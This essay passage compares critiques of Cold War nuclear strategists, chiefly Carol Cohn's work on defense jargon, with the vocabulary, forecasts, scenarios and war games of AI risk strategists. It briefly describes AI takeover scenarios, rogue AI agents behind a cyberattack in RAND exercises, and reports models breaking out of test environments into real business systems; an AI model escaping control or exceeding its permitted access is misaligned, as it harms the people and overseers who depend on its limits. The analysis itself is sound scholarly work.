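The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, disputes RAND's framing of the problem. Its *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* describes a scenario in which an AI takes control before the killing begins. The AI could then order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. If humans never regained control, it could take "billions of years" to kill everyone, so the 800,000 survivors of a plague would still face another attempt.

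The two sides disagree more about whether an AI could take control than about pathogens and gases, and RAND's three routes don't test whether it could. If it could, the number of survivors would be a poor measure of how bad the outcome was. An existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense need not kill everyone, and an AI that left a billion people alive but never let them govern themselves again would qualify. The chance of recovery in the earlier calculation would be close to zero however many people survived. Kahn could assume that the bombing would eventually stop and leave the B country free to rebuild, but someone who expects a hostile AI to stay in charge can't make that assumption.

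## Expert language and the feminist critique

Newman's review attacked the way Kahn wrote as well as what he counted, and later critics of nuclear strategy studied the strategists' language itself. The best known is Carol Cohn, a social scientist who spent a year among defense intellectuals in the mid-1980s. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), she argued that their specialist language, which she called "technostrategic," limited what they could think as well as say. People now make similar complaints about AI risk strategists. Some of her argument applies well to them, but the part most people remember, about euphemism, mostly doesn't.

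### A year at the Center

Cohn's fieldwork began in the summer of 1984 with a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons for forty-eight college teachers, ten of them women. The lecturers were defense intellectuals, nearly all of them men. She then stayed for a year at the host university's center for defense technology and arms control, which she calls "the Center." She went to lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

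Cohn studied people at the Center, not at RAND, and she arrived a generation after Kahn. By then, they had inherited a vocabulary that Kahn's colleagues had still been inventing. Her article is now closer in time to Kahn and Schelling than to the present, a point Musgrave makes in his course materials, according to *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*.

Cohn noticed the euphemisms first. A "clean bomb" releases more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" burns cities, and the dead are called "collateral damage." President Reagan had named the MX missile "the Peacekeeper," though it carried ten warheads, each at least twenty-five times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The analysts made fun of that name, but they called the MX a "damage limitation weapon" because in theory it could destroy Soviet missiles before launch.

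She also found the words fun to say. Submarine-launched cruise missiles were "slick'ems," and the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war was "kneecap." Hawks and doves, men and women all enjoyed talking this way. She found the men charming, funny and decent, which made her want to know how such people could do such work.

As she became fluent, she grew less afraid of nuclear war. She explains that decoding the acronyms took up her attention, and that mastering the words felt like mastering the weapons. The vocabulary was also that of the people who would use the bomb, so anyone speaking it adopted their perspective. She illustrates this with two passages. One draws on survivors' memories of an atomic bombing, with faceless figures screaming in black dust. In the other, a general discusses how to keep communications working in a "nuclear environment," using a vocabulary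 that could not describe the first scene.

As a small experiment, Cohn, who had learned the jargon, began asking her questions in ordinary English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simpleminded. When she went back to "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements," they talked to her at length. But in that language she could no longer raise what she cared about. The closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability," which refers to a balance of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. After a while her own concerns began to fade. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She would get excited about a clever military argument against using them first, and then realize with horror that she had forgotten the moral one.

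Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, describes how the article's ideas shaped her research career. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists* (2023) argues that scholars often cite the article but have done little of the analysis it invites.

### "Only thirty million"

Planners sometimes did say the "only" that Kahn complained audiences heard when planners hadn't said it. In "Wars, Wimps, and Women," her 1993 chapter in *Gendering War Talk*, Cohn retells a story from a physicist who had worked on models of nuclear attacks. His group changed some assumptions and found that an attack would immediately kill thirty million people rather than thirty-six million. Everyone around the table was pleased that it was only thirty million. Then the physicist realized what they were saying and blurted it out. Nobody answered or even looked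 at him. He told Cohn that he had felt like a woman and was careful never to do it again.

Cohn uses this story to explain how gender can matter in a room full of men. She argues that American culture sorts qualities into pairs, such as reason and emotion, or abstract thought and attention to particular people, and treats the first of each pair as masculine and better. Anyone who shows the second, man or woman, loses standing as an expert. People learn this quickly and censor themselves, so some concerns never come up, although nobody has forbidden them. In her account, the sexual metaphors matter less than the fear of sounding like a wimp.

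Her case across the two works comes down to four claims:

1. Bland words keep speakers from picturing the dead.
2. Abstract models take weapons as their point of reference, so people drop out of the reasoning.
3. Outsiders have to learn the jargon to get a hearing, and learning it changes what they think.
4. The speech is gendered, and this makes some concerns sound unprofessional.

Any of Cohn's claims could be true without the others. Feminist scholars have criticized talk of AI catastrophe, but apparently nobody has tested each of her claims against the vocabulary of AI risk. The tests below are therefore new, and she is not responsible for them.

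### Do AI risk strategists use euphemisms?

Four terms come up constantly in AI risk:

| Term | Meaning | What a speaker can leave unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| p(doom) | A person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster | Which disaster, and how it happens |
| Takeoff | The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it | What happens to people in the meantime |
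| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead big enough to let its holder take over the world | The taking over |
| Pivotal act | A drastic action, probably using advanced AI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one | Whom it hurts or coerces |

AI risk strategists use abstract terms, such as "takeoff" and "decisive strategic advantage," that would have fit in at the Center. But if Cohn's first claim applied to them, they would also use euphemisms for everyone dying, and they mostly don't. The 2023 statement by researchers and executives, which Cybernetic Forests' *We Need To Come Back From The Future* reprints in full, uses the word "extinction." Yudkowsky and Soares put "Everyone Dies" in the title of their book. In November 2026, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was maybe a 20 percent chance that within a year AI would prevent readers from going about life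 normally, for instance because "you are dead or enslaved."

Kahn doesn't fit the first claim either. His table of postwar states listed the number of dead in every row, and Newman objected to how openly he discussed these deaths. On this point, Kahn and the AI risk strategists resemble each other more than either resembles the people Cohn met.

Euphemism does appear when AI risk strategists discuss what they or their allies might do. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky gave "burn all GPUs," meaning the chips that run AI, as his usual example of a pivotal act. He said he didn't advocate it. He had chosen it partly because every pivotal act he knew of was too far outside acceptable opinion, and he could disown this one if somebody took offense. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected that same year that a company planning a pivotal act would give everyone else good reason to fear it.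 In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom bluntly defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough of a lead for "complete world domination," but people who use only the term can avoid mentioning world domination.

AI risk strategists describe plainly what an AI might do to them, but their vocabulary gets vaguer when they discuss who should control the technology. Cohn's contrast between the language of users and the language of victims explains this difference better than her point about euphemism does. The strategists expect to be among the victims of an AI, but they write about control as its users.

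### The Coxon and Hubinger exchange

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, a leading AI company. Coxon, 27, had spent three years researching how to train models at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..."

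Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

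The tone of this reply bothered people, even though it was not euphemistic. Biddle (2026) wrote in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that Hubinger had "casually agreed." The blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) went further in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, comparing the reply to a "fun little factoid," on a level with the news that many Anthropic employees play *Magic: the Gathering*. He thinks AI safety researchers sincerely believe what they say but have trained themselves to think about the problem coolly and abstractly, and have lost the part of themselves that would panic.

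Cohn doubted that making strategists say "mass murder" would change how they think, though she admitted it was tempting to blame their words. She thought the whole system of ideas was abstract, not just its vocabulary. Hubinger's post seems to support her view, since readers found his words detached even though they were very plain.

But this defense of Cohn makes word choice useless as evidence, because it treats both bland words and blunt words said calmly as signs that speakers have lost touch with death. The critic has to look at conduct instead. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company, used the same vocabulary and agreed about the danger, but one left and the other stayed. Lipp and Brodie also shared an expert language when they worked on RAND's hydrogen bomb study, but Lipp dropped out and Brodie carried on.

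Wennerberg's comparison also needs a correction. He says that he and most people would be out of their minds if they believed in a 10 to 50 percent chance of extinction *next year*. Hubinger's figure was more than 10 percent over ten years. If the chance is 10 percent and the risk is spread evenly, this comes to about 1 percent a year, which is close to an average American's chance of dying in the year after turning sixty. Sixty-year-olds mostly go to work. They don't expect everyone else to die with them, of course, but living calmly with a 1 percent risk doesn't require an unusual mind. (Shlegeris's 20 percent within a year, which covers enslavement and collateral damage as well as death, is much closer to what Wennerberg has in mind.)

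Wennerberg also suspects the researchers of secretly enjoying the apocalypse. Cohn said something similar about defense intellectuals, but she had much better evidence, because she had watched them for a year and noticed the pleasure in herself, while Wennerberg infers it from published posts. Some of the humor about the subject comes from campaigners rather than researchers. A week after Coxon resigned, protesters from Pause AI stood outside Downing Street spinning a "Wheel of the Probability of Doom," shown in a photograph printed with Biddle's article. Cohn thought that joking about "kneecap" let people discuss it seriously at all, and the wheel may work in the same way, though its purpose is different because the protesters want to stop what they are joking about.

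### What the models count

Cohn came to think that abstraction mattered more than euphemism. A sentence by the columnist Charles Krauthammer convinced her. He wrote that if each missile carried a single warhead and one side struck first, the "aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." Cohn couldn't see how anyone could write this about a country that a thousand nuclear bombs had just hit, until she realized that "worse off" referred to the two sides' missiles.

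The arithmetic goes like this. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo.

- With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires all 1,000 missiles destroys 500. The attacker has none left, and the victim has 500.
- With ten warheads per missile, an attacker who fires 200 missiles destroys all 1,000. The attacker has 800 left, and the victim has none.

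Based on a calculation that did not mention human beings, analysts said that missiles with many warheads "give you the incentive to strike first." Cohn objected that a government deciding whether to start a nuclear war would surely consider what it hoped to gain and how many people would die, and that the analysts had reduced the decision to a count of surviving missiles.

A strategist could fairly answer that the count is a means to an end. Single-warhead missiles would make a first strike pointless, and if that prevented a war, it would save more lives than vivid prose could. Cohn would reply that the analysts treated such questions as complete in themselves. They agreed it was valid to ask whether the weapons protected anybody, but called that a separate question, outside their expertise.

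AI risk strategists also spend much of their time on subjects other than people. A debate over whether takeoff will last days or years is about the growth of machine abilities, and it can go on for a long time without mentioning anyone who would live through it. But the strategists eventually return to people, because the outcome they want to avoid is the death or subjugation of everyone. Krauthammer's way of counting allowed him to call the country that had just launched a devastating attack the loser, but nobody who counts humans could draw a similar conclusion about extinction.

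The more serious criticism is that people appear in expert language only as a total. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, makes this point in a position paper about what it calls longtermist abstractions. The paper describes a scenario in which the possible extinction or subjugation of humanity "dwarfs the significance of all other problems," and connects this to where research money goes. At a panel on feminism and technology in May 2026, the scholar Safiya Noble argued that talk about governing AI had become too high-level and universalizing, while AI systems were already affecting particular people every day. *Gender, Power and AI* (flotisserie, 2026) reports that one of her examples was the use of AI in redrawing electoral districts in Louisiana and Indiana. Noble was criticizing talk about AI governance in general rather than extinction risk, but her criticism also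 applies to strategists who speak of "humanity" and seldom of particular people. Crary objected to longtermism on much the same grounds.

### Who gets a hearing

In Cohn's experiment with plain English, the men took her seriously only when she spoke jargon. She was a woman and an outsider in both cases, so her sex and status can't explain the difference on their own.

Plainly worded warnings about AI risk have spread widely. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, trace the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" from the 2023 statement to a speech to the European Parliament. Outsiders in the world Cohn described had to learn the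 insiders' language, whereas here a politician repeated what insiders had said in ordinary English.

Credentials seem to matter more than jargon. The activist group Stop AI carries posters saying that AI will kill us all, which is roughly what Coxon wrote, but Coxon had worked at two leading AI companies. Wennerberg describes asking, at a book talk with a tech-skeptical audience, about the activists who worry about extinction, and getting a laugh.

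At the Center, the word "peace" marked the speaker as an amateur. AI risk strategists have no real equivalent, though "stop" comes nearest. Wennerberg notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out several possible plans but gives a few short paragraphs to the one in which everybody shuts AI development down, and judges it unrealistic. Defense intellectuals dismissed "idealistic activists" in the same tone. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue for stopping, and nobody in the field regards them as outsiders. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. Some strategists think "stop" is naive, but people in the field still argue with those who say it, whereas Cohn was met with silence or condescension.

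### Gender and the feminist critics of AI risk

At the summer workshop, Cohn heard lectures about deep penetration and the need to harden missiles. One professor described India's first nuclear test as the loss of its virginity. An officer showing visitors around a submarine invited them to "pat the missile." Another lecturer explained deterrence by saying that he threatened to break his seventeen-year-old son's arm if the boy turned on the television. Scientists had cabled news of successful bomb tests as though announcing the birth of a boy. Kahn had made this sort of joke much earlier, telling a group of Air Force officers that they had "war-gasms" instead of war plans. Cohn warned against inferring anyone's motives from this imagery, since it came from the wider culture. She thought it made the weapons seem smaller and more manageable to the people who used it.

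AI risk vocabulary has very little of this. "Takeoff" comes from aviation and "alignment" from engineering. One exception is a 2025 proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He reasoned that a mother with a baby is the only known case of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one control it. Hinton casts the machine as the mother and humanity as the baby, whereas the physicists' telegrams described men giving birth to weapons. His image is gendered, but it doesn't make AI seem small.

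The 1993 essay's argument applies to AI risk strategists better than the list of metaphors does, though the result is mixed. The strategists prize calm and abstraction, and it's easy to imagine a young researcher holding back a remark like the physicist's. But their opponents call them emotional. "Doomer" is an accusation of having lost one's nerve, much like "wimp." So they may enforce the norm Cohn described among themselves and also be held to it by others.

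Feminist critics of AI risk mostly make a different argument, about who gets credit and attention. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* discusses the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It objects to the letter's heroic tone, as if its signatories were the first to see a danger. The letter cites a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, and the essay says the letter distorts their warning to fit an apocalyptic story. Bender, Gebru and others replied that they had warned about concentrated power, oppression and wasted energy, not about AI becoming too powerful. The essay contrasts the treatment of Gebru, who had lost her job at Google, with the praise Hinton received for leaving the company, and says that he hadn't supported his female colleagues' criticism while he worked there.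 It also finds something patriarchal and colonial in the image of AI as a slave that may one day rise up.

The essay's complaint about credit doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous in the way the letter's signatories feared, but its dismissal of the danger does. It calls the letter's central claim nonsense, on the ground that ChatGPT is only a text generator. That dismissal has aged badly, since in 2026 models from more than one company broke out of their test environments and into the systems of real businesses. Dame Magazine (2023) also complains about attention, saying that a reader can follow AI news for months without coming across feminist or decolonial experts.

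These critics want nearly the opposite of what Cohn wanted. Cohn thought that the experts felt too little horror and that honest talk would let them feel more. The UMBAU essay treats horror as the problem because it draws attention away from people whom AI systems and the companies behind them are already hurting. A strategist who described extinction more vividly to meet Cohn's objection would therefore strengthen the objection of the feminist critics of AI.

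### Moral restraint in RAND's war games

The main historical challenge to Cohn comes from John Emery's research in RAND's archives. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, Emery (2021) accepts that moral language hardly ever appeared in RAND's discussions, but denies that this means moral judgment was missing.

His evidence is a pair of war games from the mid-1950s, both called the Cold War Game. RAND's mathematicians built one, a greatly simplified world in which they tried to quantify politics and psychology for game theory. The social scientists thought this absurd and built the other, in which people played governments in a realistic and fairly open-ended crisis. The mathematicians' game went nuclear several times. In one round the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, after which a third player, representing an imaginary Middle East, occupied them both. The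 social scientists' game never went nuclear. One of its participants, W. P. Davison, recalled a "sense of crushing responsibility" and said that players who called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make the decisions.

Both groups used technical, unemotional language, and neither seems to have argued openly about whether using nuclear weapons was wrong. Emery concludes that realism engaged the social scientists' emotions and, with them, their moral intuitions. If he is right, an expert can talk like the people at the Center and still recoil from using nuclear weapons when it matters.

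This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two games differed in their players as well as their rules, and there weren't many rounds. Emery allows that self-interest is at least as plausible an explanation for restraint, since nuclear war is bad for everyone in it, but he argues that self-interest should have restrained both groups equally. That follows only if nuclear war was equally bad for players in both games, which may not have been the case in a heavily simplified game. If deaths counted for little under the mathematicians' rules, dropping hydrogen bombs early could have been a sensible move. In that case, Emery's study counts against Cohn's claim about vocabulary but supports her claim about models that leave people out.

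For AI risk, this suggests that the word "takeoff" matters less than what a model or exercise leaves out. Players who must take responsibility for a decision in a detailed crisis may behave differently from people filling in a spreadsheet, even if both groups use the term "decisive strategic advantage."

### Technical terms and what they do to their users

Any field needs its own words. Surgeons and epidemiologists discuss death in technical terms, and hardly anyone thinks they would do better without them. Speakers can say "takeoff" instead of repeating a long definition, and sharing the term lets them argue about how long a takeoff would last. One defense intellectual advised Cohn to learn the terms used in the nuclear debate and "decide whether it's relevant later."

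Cohn answered that learning the language changes the learner, rather than just adding to her vocabulary. Her evidence is her own experience and remarks from other newcomers that the coldness had stopped bothering them. This evidence is honest, but it comes largely from one person, and she regained enough distance to write the article. She also says that learning the language was useful and that she wouldn't advise everyone against it.

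Her own account also contains a tension about how much the language matters. Early in the article she says that it plays a central part in letting defense intellectuals think and act as they do. Near the end she suggests that it mostly hides how decisions are made, and that governments build weapons for quite different reasons and use the experts' reasoning to justify them afterwards. If so, changing how strategists talk would do little to change what governments build. Coxon and Hubinger's case looks similar. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the danger well and keep going because they are "locked in a race to get there first," and he didn't think better vocabulary would fix that.

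### Would more women change the policy?

Both fields have been mostly male. Cohn called defense intellectuals "virtually all men," and Emery names Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, as a notable exception at RAND. There doesn't seem to be a good count of AI risk strategists, but about seven in ten respondents to the 2020 effective altruism community survey were men. Women have still founded or led some important AI risk projects. Beth Barnes founded METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Katja Grace led the surveys of AI researchers that strategists often cite.

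It is less clear that a different gender balance would produce different policies. *Gender, Feminist Consciousness, and War* (1993), which used American survey data from 1991, found that women were more opposed to war than men. It found no evidence that motherhood explained the gap, some evidence that feminist beliefs did, and stronger evidence that gender itself did. A 2020 study, "The Suffragist Peace," found that democracies became less likely to start military disputes once women could vote. (Two of its four authors, Allan Dafoe and Robert Trager, later worked on AI governance.) But Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish found that European states from the fifteenth century to the twentieth were at war more often under queens than under kings.

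Evidence about voters and queens may not apply to women who become nuclear strategists, because these women have chosen the job and people already in the field have chosen them. Cohn's observations also give little reason to expect that adding women would change much by itself, since the women at the workshop learned the jargon and enjoyed it just as the men did. If she is right that a profession punishes anyone who voices certain concerns, adding women without changing that would mainly expose more people to the punishment.

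### Psychic numbing

The psychologist Paul Slovic explains expert coldness without relying on gender or jargon. He attributes it to psychic numbing, his term for the way people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims and sometimes shrink as the number rises. Someone can understand that a million deaths is ten times as many as a hundred thousand without feeling anything like ten times as bad. Slovic and Lin (2026) illustrate this with an experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports the full study.

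Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but in which more American soldiers would die. A nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6 percent supported it. Among those told it would kill 2 million, support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent.

The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, but 40 percent now chose one of the two strikes. Nearly all of them chose the smaller one, because 100,000 deaths seemed reasonable compared with 2 million.

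The members of the public in this experiment were numb to casualty figures even in plain English, without having to learn technostrategic language. If ordinary people respond this way to "2 million civilians," it isn't surprising that "all humans" sounds flat in a post on X, whoever writes it. Slovic and Lin don't make this argument about AI risk strategists. They mention Coxon's warning, then discuss a different danger, that today's AI could push human leaders into a nuclear war by flooding them with information.

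The second half of the experiment suggests that Kahn and his critics were both right about the effect of comparing death tolls. Kahn's table of "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States" set death tolls side by side, as the researchers did. He thought this would help people see that 40 million deaths are much worse than 20 million, and support for the larger strike did collapse. His critics feared it would make 20 million seem acceptable, and support for the smaller strike rose.

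Numbing predicts that newcomers and experts will both feel too little, so it can't explain Cohn's report that she felt much less after a year than she had at the start. Habituation could explain the change, as it does when medical students get used to cadavers, but so could the expert language. To tell these apart, a researcher could interview recruits to AI safety at the beginning, middle and end of their training, as Cohn did with her graduate students. Comparing the recruits with people who read just as much about AI catastrophe, but in ordinary English, would show how much of any change came from the language.

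## Probabilities, forecasts and scenarios of disaster

The missile counts that Cohn objected to came from a larger set of methods, and AI risk strategists use similar ones. They put probabilities on catastrophe, write detailed scenarios of the future, pool experts' guesses and play out crises in tabletop exercises. RAND researchers invented or developed several of these methods, but that doesn't show that AI risk strategists got them from RAND or that the methods work.

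### Cold War rationality

Paul Erickson, Lorraine Daston and four co-authors called the older methods "Cold War rationality" in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013). The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, which hosted their working group, describes it as a loose collection including game theory, systems analysis, nuclear strategy and Bayesian decision theory. In Bayesian decision theory, people choose by attaching probabilities and values to outcomes. Promoters of Cold War rationality hoped to unify the human sciences and apply the results to everything from diplomacy to farm prices.

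A common view of reasoning held the collection together. Amadae (2018) explains in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* that reason had once included judgment, such as deciding which rule fits a new case. Under the new view, being rational meant following rules that a machine could follow and always getting the same answer from the same inputs. Suppose a traveler values a trip to London at 10, Singapore at 5 and Cairo at 2. She can choose either Singapore for certain or a ticket with a 20 percent chance of London and an 80 percent chance of Cairo. The ticket is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, which is less than 5, so she should take Singapore. The calculation does not require knowing why she likes London. For the Cold War theorists, much of the appeal was that they could ignore the personalities and prejudices of the people making decisions.

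According to Snow's polemical essay *Nuclear Rationality* (2025), in 1948 RAND asked Kenneth Arrow, a 27-year-old summer intern and future Nobel laureate, to describe mathematically what the Soviet Union wanted. In its first big systems analysis, begun in 1947, RAND tried to calculate the best future bomber. Its analysts ranked designs by damage to aircraft instead of expected crew deaths and recommended low-flying propeller planes, which horrified the Air Force. Snow argues that pilots could reject bad advice about bombers because they flew them, but nobody had the experience to reject bad advice about nuclear war.

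The working group thinks Cold War rationality lost its influence from the mid-1970s. Détente made the nuclear standoff less frightening, and the American defeat in Vietnam discredited the experts who had promised that their methods would bring victory, though neither event refuted the mathematics. Amadae doubts that the influence ever declined much. She writes that RAND's staff had given up on game theory as a science of war by the 1960s, but that by the 1980s economists, lawyers and political scientists had made it their standard account of purposeful action.

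The Bayesian part reappears most clearly in AI risk work. Yudkowsky's Sequences teach it, and Bostrom's calculation about future lives has the same form as the traveler's. Game theory also reappears, in models of the race between companies or countries, but the faith in rules mostly doesn't. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and 50 percent without either breaking a rule, so the number depends on the personal judgment that the Cold War theorists wanted to remove. AI risk strategists also have a much darker view of the ideal rational actor, which ranks outcomes consistently, calculates perfectly and needs no understanding of why any of it matters. Such an actor is close to the machine that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared would kill everyone.

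### Kahn's scenarios and *AI 2027*

Kahn turned scenario writing into a method, and in the 1960s he moved it from nuclear war to the future in general. The best-known result was *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, quotes enough of Kahn's own explanations to reconstruct the procedure:

1. Pick out long-run trends. Kahn and Wiener listed thirteen.
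2. Extend them on the assumption that nothing surprising happens, which gives a "surprise-free projection."
3. Change some of the assumptions to get a handful of alternative worlds.
4. Use these worlds to argue about policy, and look for policies that would cope with several of them.

Kahn did not expect the surprise-free projection to come true. He and Wiener wrote that, out of a thousand possible futures, it might have a probability well below one in a hundred and still be more probable than any of the other 999. Elsewhere he wrote that a scenario "ought not to be used as a predictive device." He intended scenarios to stretch the imagination and give people something specific to disagree with.

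Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) say that their goal in *AI 2027*, the most widely discussed AI scenario, is instead "predictive accuracy." The scenario describes an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and soon has AI better than humans at everything. The story splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

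Kahn denied that he was forecasting, while *AI 2027* says that it is a forecast. The difference is smaller in practice. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median dates were somewhat later. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely year and still think human-level AI will probably arrive after it. This is Kahn's point about the thousand futures, though the title *AI 2027* makes it easy to miss.

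The link between the scenario in "AI 2027" and Herman Kahn's work is plausible but indirect. "AI 2027" compares itself to the US military's gaming of a war over Taiwan, so its writers knew the tradition. But oil companies were writing scenarios by the 1970s, and by 2025 a writer could have learned the technique almost anywhere.

Scenarios of either kind can mislead even when they aren't meant to. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but often makes it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than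 the suspension alone, but the second group gave it a higher probability.

### Delphi and the forecasting platforms

In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND asked seven experts to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The experts answered separately, on paper. Over several rounds, the researchers asked for their reasoning, shared relevant information without names, and invited everyone to revise. The first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, and the later ones were much closer together.

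Dalkey and Helmer's procedure, which became the Delphi method, kept the experts apart so that nobody would defer to the most senior person in the room, as can happen in committees. The experts could still agree on a wrong answer, and their estimates about bombing factories were never tested against a real attack.

A modern counterpart to Delphi is the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which 169 people estimated the risk from various threats to humanity. According to *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), their estimates of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from 0 to about 75 percent, and general experts on existential risk had the highest median of any group, 4.75 percent. The median among "superforecasters," people with excellent records on short-range questions, was below half a percent. Participants exchanged arguments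 and could earn money for persuasive ones, but the two groups hardly changed their estimates, whereas Delphi had produced agreement, though nobody could check whether it was correct.

Forecasting platforms drop the rounds. Anyone can join, change an estimate at any time and build up a score as questions resolve. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026 about 2,000 forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033, while Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record, gave about 28 percent by 2030. (The two groups don't define human-level AI in the same way, so the figures are only roughly comparable.)

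Forecasting platforms resemble Delphi in pooling many independent guesses, but they developed more directly from prediction markets and the tournaments that Philip Tetlock ran for American intelligence agencies in the 2010s. RAND now runs a forecasting platform, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has ranked first on its all-time leaderboard. This institutional connection doesn't show that the platform's method came from Delphi.

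### War games and "the day after"

War games are the one clearly documented case. In the 1950s, RAND's social scientists ran games in which people played governments in a crisis, and Emery studied the moral side of these games. In 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. *The Day After 2* (Lawson 2026) recounts how RAND borrowed the film's title in the early 1990s for a style of exercise. One well-known version, from 1996, involved hypothetical Iranian cyberattacks on the United States.

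In 2025 RAND ran "Day After AGI" exercises about AGI (AI that can match humans at nearly any intellectual task). According to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), these drew on RAND's own earlier Day After method. Ten to sixteen players meet for two hours as senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which RAND ran four times, they first face a huge cyberattack that nobody can trace. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control are behind it. In each turn, the players have to advise the President on how to respond.

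The players wanted incompatible things depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so Smith and colleagues stress the need to identify the attacker quickly. Many players also thought that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This finding concerns American preparations for an attack on the scale the designers chose. It isn't evidence that such an attack will happen, and Smith and colleagues don't claim it is. They argue that nobody knows what form AGI will take, and that playing out a crisis can show which plans are missing.

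*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through what would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. While RAND's players ask what the government should do, the companies are asking how Congress and the public will treat them, and they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. Curi's report does not connect this planning with RAND's method, so the shared "day after" name is weak evidence that one came from the other.

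### What a p(doom) figure is

Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent within the next decade" is a p(doom), a number that describes a degree of belief. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign." A consistent person who gives 10 percent is as confident of doom as of drawing the red ball from an urn with one red ball and nine white ones. But the urn's 10 percent comes from counting balls, and there is nothing to count in the case of AI.

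Estimates of p(doom) vary widely. Shendruk lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at more than 80 percent, and Yudkowsky at more than 95 percent. Some of this variation is real disagreement, and some may come from people answering different questions. A p(doom) means little without a deadline, a definition of doom and stated assumptions. Deadlines can easily shift, as when Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "next decade," which runs to 2036, and a few lines later gives his figure as the chance of destruction by 2030.

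Assumptions can be unclear too, even among professional forecasters. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they hadn't been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their published materials implied that the forecasts did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming the opposite. They wrote that their forecasts would from then on assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

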